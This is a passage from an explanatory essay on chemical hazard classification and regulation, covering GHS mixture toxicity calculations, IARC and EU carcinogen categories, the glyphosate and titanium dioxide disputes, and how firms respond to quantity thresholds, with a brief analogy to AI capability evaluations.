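A company that dilutes one kilogram of this ingredient into 25 kilograms of product still has the same amount of poison in its warehouse. But the category depends on how dangerous each mouthful is, and dilution reduces that.

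OSHA has no Category 5, but it still counts ingredients with an LD50 between 2,000 and 5,000 mg/kg when calculating a mixture's ATE. Suppose the 4% mixture is made with a solvent that has an ATE of 3,000 mg/kg instead of water. The solvent adds 0.032 to the right-hand side of the formula, which lowers the mixture's ATE to about 1,390 mg/kg and puts the product back in Category 4. Neither the solvent alone nor the 4% solution in water would have needed an acute toxicity warning in an American workplace.

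An ingredient below the usual 1% cut-off still counts if there is reason to think it affects the mixture's classification. For example, a mixture of water and 0.5% of an ingredient with an ATE of 1 mg/kg has an ATE of 200 mg/kg, which puts it in Category 3.

The formula needs a single number for each ingredient, but newer animal tests often give only a range. The GHS therefore assigns a conversion value to each category, which for oral toxicity is 100 mg/kg in Category 3 and 500 in Category 4. These values are near the bottom of their ranges, so they usually overstate toxicity. If a company knows only that an ingredient is in Category 3, it counts the ingredient as 100 even if the true LD50 is 290. A mixture of 10% of that ingredient in water then has a calculated ATE of 1,000 instead of 2,900. A company with a product just inside Category 4 therefore has some reason to pay for a more precise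 test. However, an ingredient with a true LD50 of 55 also counts as 100, which understates its toxicity.

If ingredients with no usable data make up more than 10% of the mixture, the company subtracts their percentage from the 100 on the left-hand side. With 10% of the original ingredient, 40% of unknown material and 50% water, the ATE falls from 1,000 to 600. In effect, the formula assumes that the unknown part is about as toxic as the rest. The company also has to state what percentage of the mixture has unknown toxicity, which is useful because the category alone doesn't show it.

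Additivity is only an approximation, since some chemicals make each other more poisonous. The classifier must consider any information about such effects. To use a milder category because ingredients counteract each other, the classifier must have enough data to show that they do.

### Where exposure comes in

The United Nations uses the formula "hazard × exposure = risk", and classification covers only hazard. National authorities decide what to do about exposure. Classification doesn't completely separate the two, because a substance may be left unclassified if conclusive tests show that the body can't absorb it.

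Methanol's grades are the same in a factory, on a lorry and in a garage, while the rules differ:

- In workplaces, both the EU and the US set a limit of 200 parts per million in air, averaged over an eight-hour day. An employer can meet it with better ventilation, which does nothing to the methanol's category.
- In transport, a drum of methanol needs labels for both flammability and toxicity. Transport rules cover swallowed poisons only up to 300 mg/kg and generally leave out long-term effects, because drivers aren't expected to have that kind of exposure.
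- In shops, the EU bans the sale to the public of windscreen washing and defrosting fluids that contain 0.6% methanol or more. Some people were drinking washer fluid as cheap alcohol, and some of them died or lost their sight.

The mixture formula would not have led anyone to the third rule. A company that knows only that methanol is in Category 3 uses an acute toxicity estimate (ATE) of 100 mg/kg. A fluid with 1% methanol then has an ATE of 10,000 mg/kg, which is outside every category. Regulators had to know who was drinking the fluid and how much, and no classification includes that information.

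A factory worker who handles a drug's ingredients may need GHS warnings, but a patient who takes the drug doesn't get them, because a drug regulator has already judged the risk of the prescribed dose. Authorities may allow labels on consumer products to be based on the likelihood of injury, so a label can leave out a long-term hazard, such as cancer, that a label based on hazard alone would mention. Countries disagree about this, and some hold that consumers have a right to know about a hazard however small the risk.

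### The difference between 299 and 301

If a substance's oral acute toxicity estimate rises from 299 to 301 mg/kg, its label changes from a skull and crossbones to an exclamation mark, from "Danger" to "Warning", and from "Toxic if swallowed" to "Harmful if swallowed". The substance also falls outside the transport rules for swallowed poisons. A further rise to 2,000 mg/kg changes neither the label nor the transport status. A single LD50 measurement is far too imprecise to establish which side of 300 mg/kg such a substance is on.

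Expert judgement adds more variation. When there are LD50s from several species, the classifier should, under the GHS, choose the most appropriate value from the sound tests and weigh it against any human evidence. Two competent toxicologists could choose differently. The classifier often works for the company that sells the product, and that company would usually prefer the milder label.

Countries can also choose which parts of the system to adopt, which the UN calls the "building block" approach. A country may leave out a whole hazard class or its mildest categories, but it may not move a cut-off or skip a category in the middle, because that would change what the categories mean. Neither the US nor the EU uses Category 5. A product with an ATE of 2,500 can therefore be labelled "May be harmful if swallowed" in one country and carry no acute toxicity warning in another.

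Authorities accept all this largely because the alternatives are worse. There are too many chemicals for any government to regulate one by one, so companies have to do most of the work, and they need rules simple enough to apply themselves. Fixed cut-offs also let an exporter classify a product once and let a country with no system of its own adopt a ready-made one. Relying on existing test results saves money and reduces animal testing.

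This seems like a good trade-off for labels. A worker who reads "Harmful" instead of "Toxic" is still warned, so a mistake near the boundary does limited harm. The trade-off gets worse as the consequences of crossing a cutoff grow. If an LD50 below 300 mg/kg meant a total ban, companies would have good reason to dispute every result near that value, and regulators would need much better evidence than a rat test can provide.

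### The latest revision

The UN revises the GHS every two years. CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* reports that the current edition appeared online on 12 September 2025. The biggest addition is probably a hazard class for substances that contribute to global warming, which shares a chapter now titled *Hazardous to the atmospheric system* with damage to the ozone layer (2025). A practical advantage of grading hazards separately is that adding this class did not require anyone to revisit a substance's acute toxicity grade.

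The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) lists the other main changes, including clearer criteria for aerosols, guidance on classifying skin allergens without animal tests, and guidance on gases that suffocate people by displacing oxygen. The list mentions no change to the acute toxicity cut-offs.

National and EU laws lag behind the UN's latest edition of the system. OSHA's *International Programs* page says that the US updated its workplace rules in 2024 to align mainly with the seventh edition. ChemRadar's *EU Notifies WTO of Major CLP Regulation Revision Draft* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the European Commission notified the World Trade Organization of a draft that would bring material from the eighth to eleventh editions into EU law. According to Lisam (2026), the draft adopts only part of the eleventh, mainly the provisions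 on aerosols and on mixtures that cause skin allergies. The UN committee is already working on a twelfth edition, and according to CIRS Group, the draft changes from July 2026 mostly concern physical hazards and the wording of precautions.

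## Carcinogen classes: grading evidence instead of potency

Cancer categories rank substances by how confident scientists are that they cause cancer at all, whereas acute toxicity categories rank them by how small a dose can kill. A better study can therefore move a substance into a higher cancer category even though the substance causes no more cancer than before.

The best-known list comes from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO). Since the early 1970s, IARC has brought together outside experts to review the evidence on chemicals, occupations, foods and other possible causes of cancer. The experts put each one in a group:

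| Group | Meaning | Usual basis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people | Tobacco smoking |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence of a mechanism | Red meat |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | One of those three | Titanium dioxide |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Anything else | Caffeine |

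The words "probably" and "possibly" in IARC's categories rank the strength of evidence and have "no quantitative significance" (IARC, 2019). "Limited" evidence in people means that studies found more cancer among those exposed and a causal link is credible, but the experts could not confidently rule out chance, bias or some other difference between the groups. Group 3 is not a finding of safety. It often means that nobody has done the research, so a potent carcinogen could be in Group 3 simply because it is obscure.

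### Bacon and cigarettes

In October 2015, IARC put processed meat, such as bacon and ham, in Group 1 alongside tobacco smoking and asbestos. WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a Q&A published the same day, explained that being in the same group did not make them equally dangerous. The experts were convinced that processed meat causes bowel cancer, but the effect is fairly small. Eating 50 grams a day raises the risk by about 18%. If five people in a hundred would otherwise get bowel cancer during their lives, about six would if they all ate that much. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by roughly 15 to 30.

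WHO cites estimates of 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about a million from smoking. These figures depend partly on how many people smoke or eat processed meat, so they measure risk rather than hazard. Red meat is in the lower Group 2A, but the same researchers estimated that it could account for 50,000 deaths a year, more than processed meat, if the link turns out to be causal.

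IARC names hazards even when the risk looks low, because many people may be exposed to small amounts and in many populations nobody has measured the exposure. An earlier version of its rules, in a copy posted by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know (2017), also warned that new uses or unforeseen exposures could make the risk much higher later. IARC leaves regulation to governments. In 2019 it changed the title of its series from the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" to the identification of carcinogenic "hazards", which was probably overdue.

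Critics have also accused IARC's experts of bias and of overlooking weaknesses in studies. More than a hundred scientists, many of whom had served on its panels, rejected these criticisms in the article *IARC Monographs* (Pearce, Blair and colleagues, 2015). But they agreed that identifying a hazard is not enough to predict the size of a risk, which requires data on how cancer rates change with exposure.

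### A billionfold range in one category

The GHS and EU categories for cancer are also based mainly on the strength of the evidence. Category 1A is for known human carcinogens, mostly on evidence from people. Category 1B is for presumed carcinogens, mostly on evidence from animals, and Category 2 is for suspected carcinogens. The labels, "May cause cancer" for Category 1 and "Suspected of causing cancer" for Category 2, don't indicate how much of the substance it would take to cause cancer.

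The dose needed to cause tumours in animals varies by up to a billionfold, according to EU guidance quoted in *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk controversy* (Doe, Boobis and colleagues, 2021). A later paper by the same team, *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity* (2022), gives a range of about ten millionfold. Even the smaller figure exceeds the 500,000-fold range of lethal doses in the rat data described earlier. The GHS doesn't divide carcinogenic doses into bands, although it divides lethal doses into five.

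One measure of carcinogenic potency is the T25, the daily dose that gives tumours to an extra 25% of animals over a lifetime. A substance with a T25 of 0.1 mg/kg and one with a T25 of 1,000 mg/kg would both normally go in Category 1B if the animal evidence for them were equally good. If people respond like the animals and risk falls in proportion to dose, someone who takes in 0.001 mg/kg every day has an added cancer risk of about 1 in 400 from the potent substance and 1 in 4 million from the weak one.

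The EU makes some allowance for potency in mixtures. A product normally counts as carcinogenic if it contains at least 0.1% of a Category 1 carcinogen. An expert group decided in 1999 that this limit was too lax for some very potent substances and too strict for some weak ones. It proposed three potency bands, in which a T25 below 1 mg/kg a day counts as high potency and one above 100 mg/kg a day counts as low. Regulators use the bands to adjust the concentration limit, but a substance's own category stays the same.

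### Three levels of grading

Doe and colleagues (2021) describe three levels at which regulators can grade a hazard:

| Level | What it records | Where regulators use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, binary | Whether the substance can cause a type of harm | Cancer, genetic damage, harm to reproduction |
| 2, banded | A few grades of severity, potency or both | Acute toxicity, skin irritation, organ damage |
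| 3, continuous | A dose, such as an acceptable daily intake, calculated for each substance | Full risk assessment |

IARC's four groups can be called binary because they all concern the same yes-or-no question, whether an agent can cause cancer. The groups differ in how confident IARC is in the answer, and they don't separate strong carcinogens from weak ones.

Much of the argument over European chemical law is about whether regulators should act on hazard alone or on risk. Doe and colleagues think this is really an argument about binary grading. If a substance can only be classed as hazardous or not, and a hazardous classification leads to a ban, both sides have a strong reason to fight over that decision and gather evidence to support their own position. Regulators also lose intermediate options, such as limiting a substance's concentration. Banning a well-studied substance may lead companies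 to switch to a less studied one that turns out to be worse.

The team's 2022 proposal would grade carcinogens in bands too, based on their potency and how they cause cancer. A substance that directly mutates DNA would fall in Category A, the strictest, if its potency is high or medium. One that causes tumours only by first poisoning tissue would fall in B if its potency is high and in C otherwise. Aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin found on badly stored nuts and grain, would fall in Category A because it mutates DNA at very low doses. Regulators could still ban Category A substances outright, but would set limits based on dose for B and C.

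One of the 2021 paper's ten authors, Douglas Wolf, works for the pesticide maker Syngenta, whose products can lose EU approval under hazard-based rules. Five others list themselves as consultants or give a consultancy as their affiliation. Doe and Boobis have served with ECETOC, a scientific association funded by chemical companies. The paper reports no specific funding. Several authors have worked for or advised public regulators, and two have served with IARC. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but a change from binary to banded grading would probably help companies like Syngenta.

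The argument also has support outside industry. In *The "EU chemicals strategy for sustainability" questions regulatory toxicology as we know it* (2021), Herzler, Marx-Stoelting and colleagues at Germany's public risk assessment institute warned that a move towards hazard-based rules would probably produce an "inherently arbitrary and inconsistent" system.

I would put less weight on the number of categories than Doe and colleagues do.

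Disputes depend mostly on the consequences of crossing a boundary, so a scheme with five bands would produce the same disputes if one band carried a ban. The paper also accepts binary grading where no dose is safe, which arguably concedes too much. In the T25 example, neither substance has a safe dose, yet one is 10,000 times as dangerous as the other at the same intake.

### The case for acting on hazard

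Under EU pesticide law, regulators normally cannot approve a Category 1 carcinogen unless people's exposure is negligible. Supporters of such rules mostly argue from how little anyone knows about exposure. *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026), by the Swedish campaign group ChemSec, states that "we don't even know where all hazardous chemicals are used." A regulator who must estimate exposure before acting depends heavily on information from the companies that make and use the substance, and those companies have little reason to provide it quickly.

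ChemSec favours what the EU calls the generic risk approach. Regulators assume that people will come into contact with any widely used product, and restrict the most harmful substances in it without calculating a dose for each use. This is less extreme than ignoring exposure, because regulators still take exposure into account but assume it instead of estimating it.

The default is faster. ChemSec's *Explained* (2025) reports that between 2011 and 2022 the EU adopted about 2.5 restrictions a year based on specific risk assessments, against a forecast of 11. It also cites European Commission estimates that relying mainly on such assessments would cost authorities and companies €5 billion to €6.3 billion over 30 years, compared with €900 million for restricting carcinogens and similar substances by the generic approach. These totals may not cover the same substances, so they are at best a rough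 guide to the saving.

Lawyers made a similar case to Canadian parliamentary committees, according to transcripts on openparliament.ca. Lynda Collins, a law professor, said that identifying a carcinogen is hard enough, and that if you add exposure estimates, "You compound the uncertainty". Joseph Castrilli, an environmental lawyer, said that many substances that were supposed to involve no exposure had turned up in the Canadian environment.

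ChemSec's other main argument is that "for many of the most harmful substances there is no safe level of exposure". Its example is bisphenol A, which is used in some plastics and can interfere with hormones. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set a tolerable daily intake in 2006, then cut it about tenfold in 2015 and by a further factor of 20,000 in 2023. On EFSA's later view, people who had trusted the original limit were taking in far too much. ChemSec concludes that the EU should have banned bisphenol A decades ago.

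Most of these arguments are against waiting for exposure data, not against grading potency. Regulators can often estimate potency from the same animal studies that revealed the hazard. A law could ban potent carcinogens by default and set concentration limits for weak ones without asking companies how customers use their products.

Slama, Bourguignon and colleagues (2016), in *Scientific Issues Relevant to Setting Regulatory Criteria to Identify Endocrine-Disrupting Substances*, object to potency itself, which the Commission was considering as a criterion for chemicals that disrupt hormones. They point out that potency is one arbitrarily chosen point on a dose-response curve, and that two curves can cross. Under the logistic formula used earlier for the LD50, a substance with a midpoint of 100 mg/kg and a slope of 10 looks more potent than one with a midpoint of 200 mg/kg and a slope of 2.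 But the ranking reverses at the dose that affects 10% of animals, which is about 60 mg/kg for the first substance and 16 mg/kg for the second. For some hormone disruptors, the response may not even rise steadily with dose.

Slama and colleagues add that potency means little without exposure, because a weak substance that everyone encounters can do more harm than a strong one that few encounter. They argue that politicians who want to regulate by risk should change the law openly, not bring in risk assessment "by the back door". This is a good objection to using potency to decide whether something is a hazard, but a weaker one to potency bands for substances already identified as carcinogens, where a millionfold difference in potency is unlikely to depend on whether someone measures at 10% or 50%.

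### Glyphosate

In March 2015, IARC put glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, in Group 2A. Its experts found limited evidence of a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, in people who worked with it. They also found sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals and strong evidence that it could damage DNA. In May 2016, a joint meeting of pesticide experts from WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

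WHO's two assessments could both be right. IARC considered whether glyphosate can cause cancer under any circumstances, including in someone who sprays it for a living, while the joint meeting considered traces in food. Similarly, asbestos is a carcinogen, but an undisturbed asbestos roof is a small risk to a passer-by.

This explanation is popular, but it covers only part of the dispute. The European Chemicals Agency also asked about hazard and not exposure. It decided in 2017, and again in 2022, that the evidence did not justify any cancer category. EFSA likewise concluded in 2015 that glyphosate was unlikely to be a carcinogenic *hazard*. These bodies disagreed with IARC about the evidence:

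- IARC uses only publicly available studies, while the European agencies also reviewed unpublished studies from manufacturers.
- IARC considered studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while EFSA's conclusion concerned glyphosate alone.
- They read the animal studies differently. IARC gave weight to tests for a rising trend in tumours across all the doses, and EFSA relied more on comparing each dosed group with the undosed animals.

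A Category 1B classification would normally have kept glyphosate off the European market. Without one, the Commission renewed its approval in 2023 for ten years. California, whose law ties its list of carcinogens partly to IARC's findings, added glyphosate in 2017. Sellers would have had to print a cancer warning, but federal courts blocked the requirement, partly because most regulators disagreed with IARC. Shoppers would probably have read the warning as a statement about their own risk, although IARC's grade was meant to summarise evidence.

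### Titanium dioxide

In 2016, the French health and safety agency proposed that the EU classify titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in products such as paint and paper, as a Category 1B carcinogen when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee preferred Category 2. In 2019, the Commission adopted Category 2 for powders in which at least 1% of particles are small enough to breathe in (10 micrometres across or less).

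Manufacturers and users sued. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022, and the higher Court of Justice upheld the result in August 2025. The annulment rests on a narrower ground than the one people often cite, that the hazard was not "intrinsic" to titanium dioxide, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium dioxide* (2025) explains.

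The narrower issue was a study in which rats developed tumours after breathing the dust. The committee had to judge whether the dose had overloaded the rats' lungs so badly that the tumours were poor evidence about ordinary exposure. That depends partly on how much space the dust takes up. Titanium dioxide particles clump together with gaps between them, so a gram of clumps fills more of the lung than a gram of solid pigment. The General Court found that the committee had chosen a density that didn't properly account for these gaps. The Court of Justice thought the lower court had gone too far by deciding which density was appropriate, since that was a question for scientists. But it agreed that the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors, which was enough to annul the classification.

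The General Court had also ruled that the substance lacked the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, because the tumours depended on large amounts of fine particles accumulating in the lungs. France and the Commission disputed this reading of the law. The Court of Justice did not examine the point because it could uphold the annulment without it. Antoine Bailleux, a legal scholar, notes that the case leaves difficult questions about what "intrinsic properties" means.

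Doe and colleagues (2022) argue that carcinogenicity is never intrinsic, because it depends on dose, route, duration and species. This argument seems too broad, since it would mean that lethal toxicity, which also depends on dose, is not intrinsic either. A property can be intrinsic even if it appears only under certain conditions, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. A better argument for the manufacturers is that many other poorly soluble dusts cause similar tumours in overloaded rat lungs, so the hazard may come from fine dust in general rather than titanium dioxide in particular.

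The Official Journal of the European Union's *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2 via inhalation* (2025) confirmed in December that the classification no longer applies. The courts did not find titanium dioxide safe, and IARC still lists it in Group 2B. ChemSec wrote in June 2026 that there was "not one single example" of the EU acting too early or too forcefully on harmful chemicals. Manufacturers would presumably cite the titanium dioxide classification as an example, but a faulty assessment doesn't show that its conclusion was false.

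### What "we cannot rule it out" means

The EU had meanwhile banned titanium dioxide as a food additive in 2022. The ban followed an EFSA assessment that could not rule out DNA damage, according to *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* by foodwatch, another campaign group. EFSA had not estimated how many people would fall ill. The ban was still reasonable because the additive mostly whitens sweets and sauces, so little is lost without it. The EU continued to allow the same pigment in medicines, where replacing it could disrupt supplies that patients need.

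AI developers now sometimes report that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability in a new model. Like "limited evidence" in an IARC review, this describes what the tests have established. The model may have come close to doing something catastrophic, or the tests may have been too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Safeguards may be sensible in either case while the developer finds out more, but the developer needs better tests if the existing ones were too easy, and lasting safeguards if the model nearly did something catastrophic. To choose between these responses, the developer has to estimate separately how much harm the model could do if it has the capability.

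## Quantity thresholds in chemical law and how firms respond

A substance's hazard category does not depend on how much of it a firm holds. Many chemical laws therefore impose duties only on firms that make, store or release more than a set amount. Quantity is a rough proxy for exposure, much as training compute is for an AI model's abilities. A firm can often reduce the quantity that a regulator counts without reducing the danger proportionally.

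### What each threshold counts

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The U.S. Congress responded by enacting the first two regimes in this table in 1986 and 1990.

| Regime | What counts | Threshold | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Toxics Release Inventory | Amount of a chemical that a site handles in a year | 25,000 pounds made or processed, or 10,000 pounds used in other ways | Report releases publicly |
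| US Risk Management Program | Amount in one process at any one time | Varies, e.g. 2,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 of ammonia | Plan for and prevent accidents |
| EU REACH | Amount that one firm makes or imports in a year | 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes | Register, with more safety data at each step |
| US rules on toxic air pollutants | Amount that a site could emit in a year | 10 tons of one pollutant or 25 tons of all combined | Meet the strictest emission standards |

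Some of these quantities track exposure better than others. The accident programme's thresholds probably track it best, because a single accident can release everything in a tank. The Toxics Release Inventory's thresholds track it less well, because they depend on how much of a chemical a plant handles rather than how much it releases. A plant that processes 26,000 pounds of a solvent must file even if it loses none, while one that processes 24,000 pounds does not have to, even if half of it evaporates. The inventory also exempts sites with fewer than ten full-time employees.

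REACH applies its tonnage thresholds to each firm separately. At 10 tonnes a firm must write a chemical safety report, and at 100 tonnes it normally needs a 90-day animal study of the kind used to classify organ damage. If sixty firms each import 90 tonnes of a substance, Europe receives 5,400 tonnes, but no firm reaches the 100-tonne threshold.

The 10-ton threshold for air pollutants is the same for methanol and mercury. Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set lower thresholds for more potent or persistent pollutants, but the general thresholds remain 10 and 25 tons.

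### Clustering below the threshold

If firms ignored a threshold, the number of plants should change smoothly with chemical quantity. A cluster of plants just below the threshold and a gap just above it, which economists call bunching, suggest that firms are adjusting to stay below it.

Evidence on whether firms bunch just below thresholds is thin, mainly because researchers need data from both sides of a threshold to detect bunching. A plant below the thresholds for the Toxics Release Inventory or the accident programme usually files nothing. REACH registrations are public, but they generally give tonnages only as ranges, so an outsider can't distinguish a firm at 99 tonnes from one at 11. Economists have studied the question for toxic chemicals since at least *Strategic Response to Regulatory Thresholds* (Bennear 2005), but there seems to be no good estimate of bunching for REACH or the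 accident programme.

Air pollution permits are a better source of data because small plants need them too. Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, collected permit data for 46,348 facilities in nine US states, with about half of the data from Illinois. A permit gives the plant's "potential to emit", the most it could release in a year given its design, its pollution controls and any limit on its operating hours. A plant becomes a "major source" when its potential to emit reaches a threshold, usually 100 tons a year for ordinary pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. Major sources face tighter standards, more frequent permit renewals and heavier enforcement. The enforcement difference is about half a standard deviation on an index of inspections, violations and penalties.

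The team found substantial bunching below the 100-ton threshold. In their fitted model, plants avoid the range from 100 to about 124 tons because those that would otherwise fall in it do better by getting under 100. Only larger plants find it worthwhile to stay above the threshold.

A plant can stay below the threshold by fitting filters, making less, or having its engineers calculate a lower figure for its potential emissions. If plants mainly relied on calculation, those just below the threshold should emit an unusually large share of their stated potential. Ozaltun and colleagues compared the permits with state emissions records and found that the share stays at around a fifth on both sides of the threshold. This suggests that plants mostly respond by fitting filters or making less, though a difference of a few percentage points could conceal some recalculation.

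This is the best evidence available, but it concerns a related rule. About 82% of the data concern the 100-ton threshold, and none test the 10- and 25-ton thresholds for toxic pollutants. The team's preliminary estimates are that major-source rules cost firms roughly $400 per ton of nitrogen oxides and $3,000 per ton of particulates. The team had not yet worked out whether a different policy would be better.

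Greenhouse gas rules show a similar pattern. Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, found that 40% of firms in Californian data were small enough to be exempt from the state's carbon market. Emissions clustered near the exemption threshold after the rules began.

Thresholds can also distort the record of progress, even when no one intends it. Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical and releases 5,000 of them. The next year it processes 24,000 pounds and releases 4,600. Its releases have fallen by 400 pounds, but the reported national total falls by 5,000 because the plant no longer has to report.

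### Plants that gave up chlorine

Thresholds have also helped remove dangers. Water and sewage plants disinfect with chlorine, and many once stored it near cities as a liquefied gas in large cylinders or rail cars. A plant that switches to bleach no longer needs that stock and can leave the Risk Management Program, but it must notify EPA when it does.

Paul Orum followed up on departures of this kind in *Preventing Toxic Terrorism* (2006), written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank. He identified 284 facilities in 47 states that had switched to less dangerous chemicals or processes, or moved to safer locations. By the survey's count, at least 30 million people were no longer under threat from a major gas cloud from these sites. Of the facilities that reported costs, about half had spent less than $100,000.

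The 30 million figure comes from the plants' worst-case estimates, which count everyone within a circle, even though the wind would carry a real cloud in one direction. The facilities most often said they changed for the safety and security of workers and neighbours, and they also mentioned regulatory savings. The Blue Plains sewage works in Washington, D.C., gave up its chlorine within months of the September 2001 attacks, clearly mainly for fear of terrorism. The threshold was therefore part of the reason for the changes, but nobody knows how large a part.

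A separate federal programme on chemical security, which began in 2007, seems to have had a similar effect. By 2014 the Department of Homeland Security was reporting that more than 3,000 facilities had removed, reduced or changed their holdings of chemicals the programme covered. That total includes both plants that got rid of a chemical and plants that kept less of it at a time. Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023.

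Both programmes relied on firms to report themselves. In 2009 EPA's Inspector General reported finding 48 facilities in five states that had declared large stocks of covered chemicals under another law but had filed no accident plan. In 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The owner had reported its ammonium nitrate to the state but not to Homeland Security, although its stock was hundreds of times the security threshold. In both cases firms failed to file, rather than carefully managing a quantity near the threshold, so an economist looking for bunching would miss them.

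The accident programme still exists, but in February 2026 EPA proposed loosening requirements it had added in 2024. EPA expects this to save firms about $240 million a year. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that the change was still a proposal in July and that accidental releases that injured or killed people had risen by nearly 50% in recent years.

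### Moving the chemical somewhere else

Suppose a waterworks uses 20,000 pounds of chlorine a year, in 2,000-pound cylinders. If it takes delivery of five cylinders at a time, it has up to 10,000 pounds on site and falls under the accident programme. If it takes one at a time, it stays below the 2,500-pound threshold and is not covered.

The second arrangement is partly an improvement. The worst possible leak at the waterworks is now a fifth as large, and the staff still connect ten cylinders a year, so they have no more chances to make a mistake than before. But lorries now make ten trips instead of two, and the cylinders that used to be stored at the waterworks are stored at the supplier's depot. Whether people are safer overall depends on where the depot is and how well its owner runs it.

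The same question applies to bleach, because manufacturers usually make it from chlorine. When a city's waterworks switches from chlorine to bleach, some of the chlorine moves to a bleach factory. The switch is still likely to be worthwhile if the factory is far from houses and has staff who handle chlorine every day.

Firms can also take advantage of the programme's rule that stock is counted per process, so two stores that are far enough apart count separately. A rail car counts if it is connected to the plant's equipment, but not if it is waiting on a siding as part of its journey. Some power stations buy ammonia as a 19% solution because the programme covers only solutions of 20% or more. These options are well known in the industry, but there is little evidence on how much hazardous material they keep out of the programme.

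The best numbers on transfers come from rules that vary by place, not by quantity. The ozone rules of the US Clean Air Act are stricter in counties with dirty air. *Intrafirm Leakage*, a CESifo working paper, finds that companies with plants in both kinds of county offset the cuts at their regulated plants by polluting more at unregulated plants and moving other plants out of the regulated areas. Companies could presumably respond to a tonnage threshold in the same way, but they would need several sites, and many firms near a quantity threshold have only one.

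### Lower numbers on paper

The air rules use potential emissions because a plant's actual emissions vary with demand for its products. Potential emissions are closer to hazard than to exposure, since they describe what the plant could release rather than what it does release. But the calculation also takes operating limits into account, so a permit can change the result even if nothing else changes.

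A hypothetical paint shop releases 5 pounds of a toxic solvent for every hour it runs. If it ran all 8,760 hours in a year, it would emit 43,800 pounds, or about 22 tons (an American ton is 2,000 pounds), and this potential makes it a major source. In practice the shop works a single shift of 2,000 hours a year and emits 5 tons. If it accepts a permit limit of 3,900 hours, its potential drops to 9.75 tons and it avoids the major-source rules, though it still emits 5 tons.

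EPA calls such plants "synthetic minor" sources, and they are legal. The limit has some value if someone enforces it, because the owner then can't add a third shift without returning to the stricter rules. EPA used to require that limits be enforceable by the federal government and by citizens in federal court, but in 1995 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA hadn't justified this requirement. According to EPA's *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2023), a limit that only a state can enforce may also count. The permit must give an accurate limit, the period it covers and a way of checking compliance, including monitoring and records, so a statement that the plant doesn't expect to run at night would not qualify.

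### Adding up, and lower thresholds

The simplest defence against splitting is to add the pieces together. The Clean Air Act counts all sources on adjoining land under common control as one, so a company can't avoid a threshold by giving each building its own permit. The Act also adds pollutants together, with a combined threshold of 25 tons. A plant that emits 9 tons each of three toxic substances stays below the 10-ton threshold for each one, but it is a major source because its emissions total 27 tons. The Toxics Release Inventory has no combined threshold, so a plant could process 24,000 pounds of each of three solvents without reporting any of them.

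The EU's Seveso rules on major accidents add up substances in a more refined way. They start from the acute toxicity categories, and the basic duties begin at 5 tonnes for a substance in Category 1 and generally at 50 tonnes for one in Category 2. Some substances have their own figures, such as 10 tonnes for chlorine. For a site with several toxic substances, the operator divides each quantity by its threshold and adds the results:

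quantity 1 / threshold 1 + quantity 2 / threshold 2 + … ≥ 1

A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of a Category 2 poison scores 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1, so the rules apply even though neither substance reaches its own threshold. The calculation is much like the formula for mixtures, and the law is one of the few that combine a hazard grade with a quantity. It requires more bookkeeping, and an operator near the threshold has to recalculate whenever its stock changes.

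Adding up quantities works less well across companies. Regulators have to decide who controls a site, which can be hard when one firm owns the land and another runs the equipment. REACH avoids the problem by not adding quantities across companies, even when two subsidiaries have the same parent. Firms that register the same substance are supposed to share data, which reduces the saving from splitting production between companies but doesn't remove it.

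Persistent substances need lower thresholds because annual quantity is a particularly bad guide to exposure for them. If a substance breaks down with a fixed half-life, steady releases build up to a stock of

stock = annual release × half-life in years / 0.693

The amount of a chemical in the environment levels off at about 14 times the annual release if its half-life is ten years, and at about 3% of the annual release if its half-life is one week. Two plants that release the same tonnage each year can therefore leave amounts that differ by a factor of more than 500.

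The Toxics Release Inventory sets much lower thresholds for persistent substances, at 100 pounds for many of them, 10 pounds for mercury and a tenth of a gram for dioxins. State law can also lower thresholds for other reasons. Justia's *2021 Massachusetts General Laws* (2021) gives a threshold of 25,000 pounds a year for making or processing a toxic substance, but 1,000 pounds for a "higher hazard" one. The drawback is that lower thresholds cover many small firms, including some that must pay for measurements just to learn that they have nothing to report.

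A low threshold achieves little if firms can ignore small concentrations. The inventory normally lets a plant leave out an ingredient that makes up less than 1% of a mixture, or 0.1% for a carcinogen. This exemption weakened the 100-pound threshold that PFAS, the "forever chemicals", had from the start. A plant that processed a million pounds of a product containing 0.5% PFAS handled 5,000 pounds of PFAS, fifty times the threshold, but could leave all of it out of its count. EPA removed the exemption for the listed PFAS starting with the 2024 reporting year. Firms now need to know about traces their suppliers may never have measured, so EPA also ended the exemption in its rules on what suppliers must tell their customers.

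### "Once in, always in"

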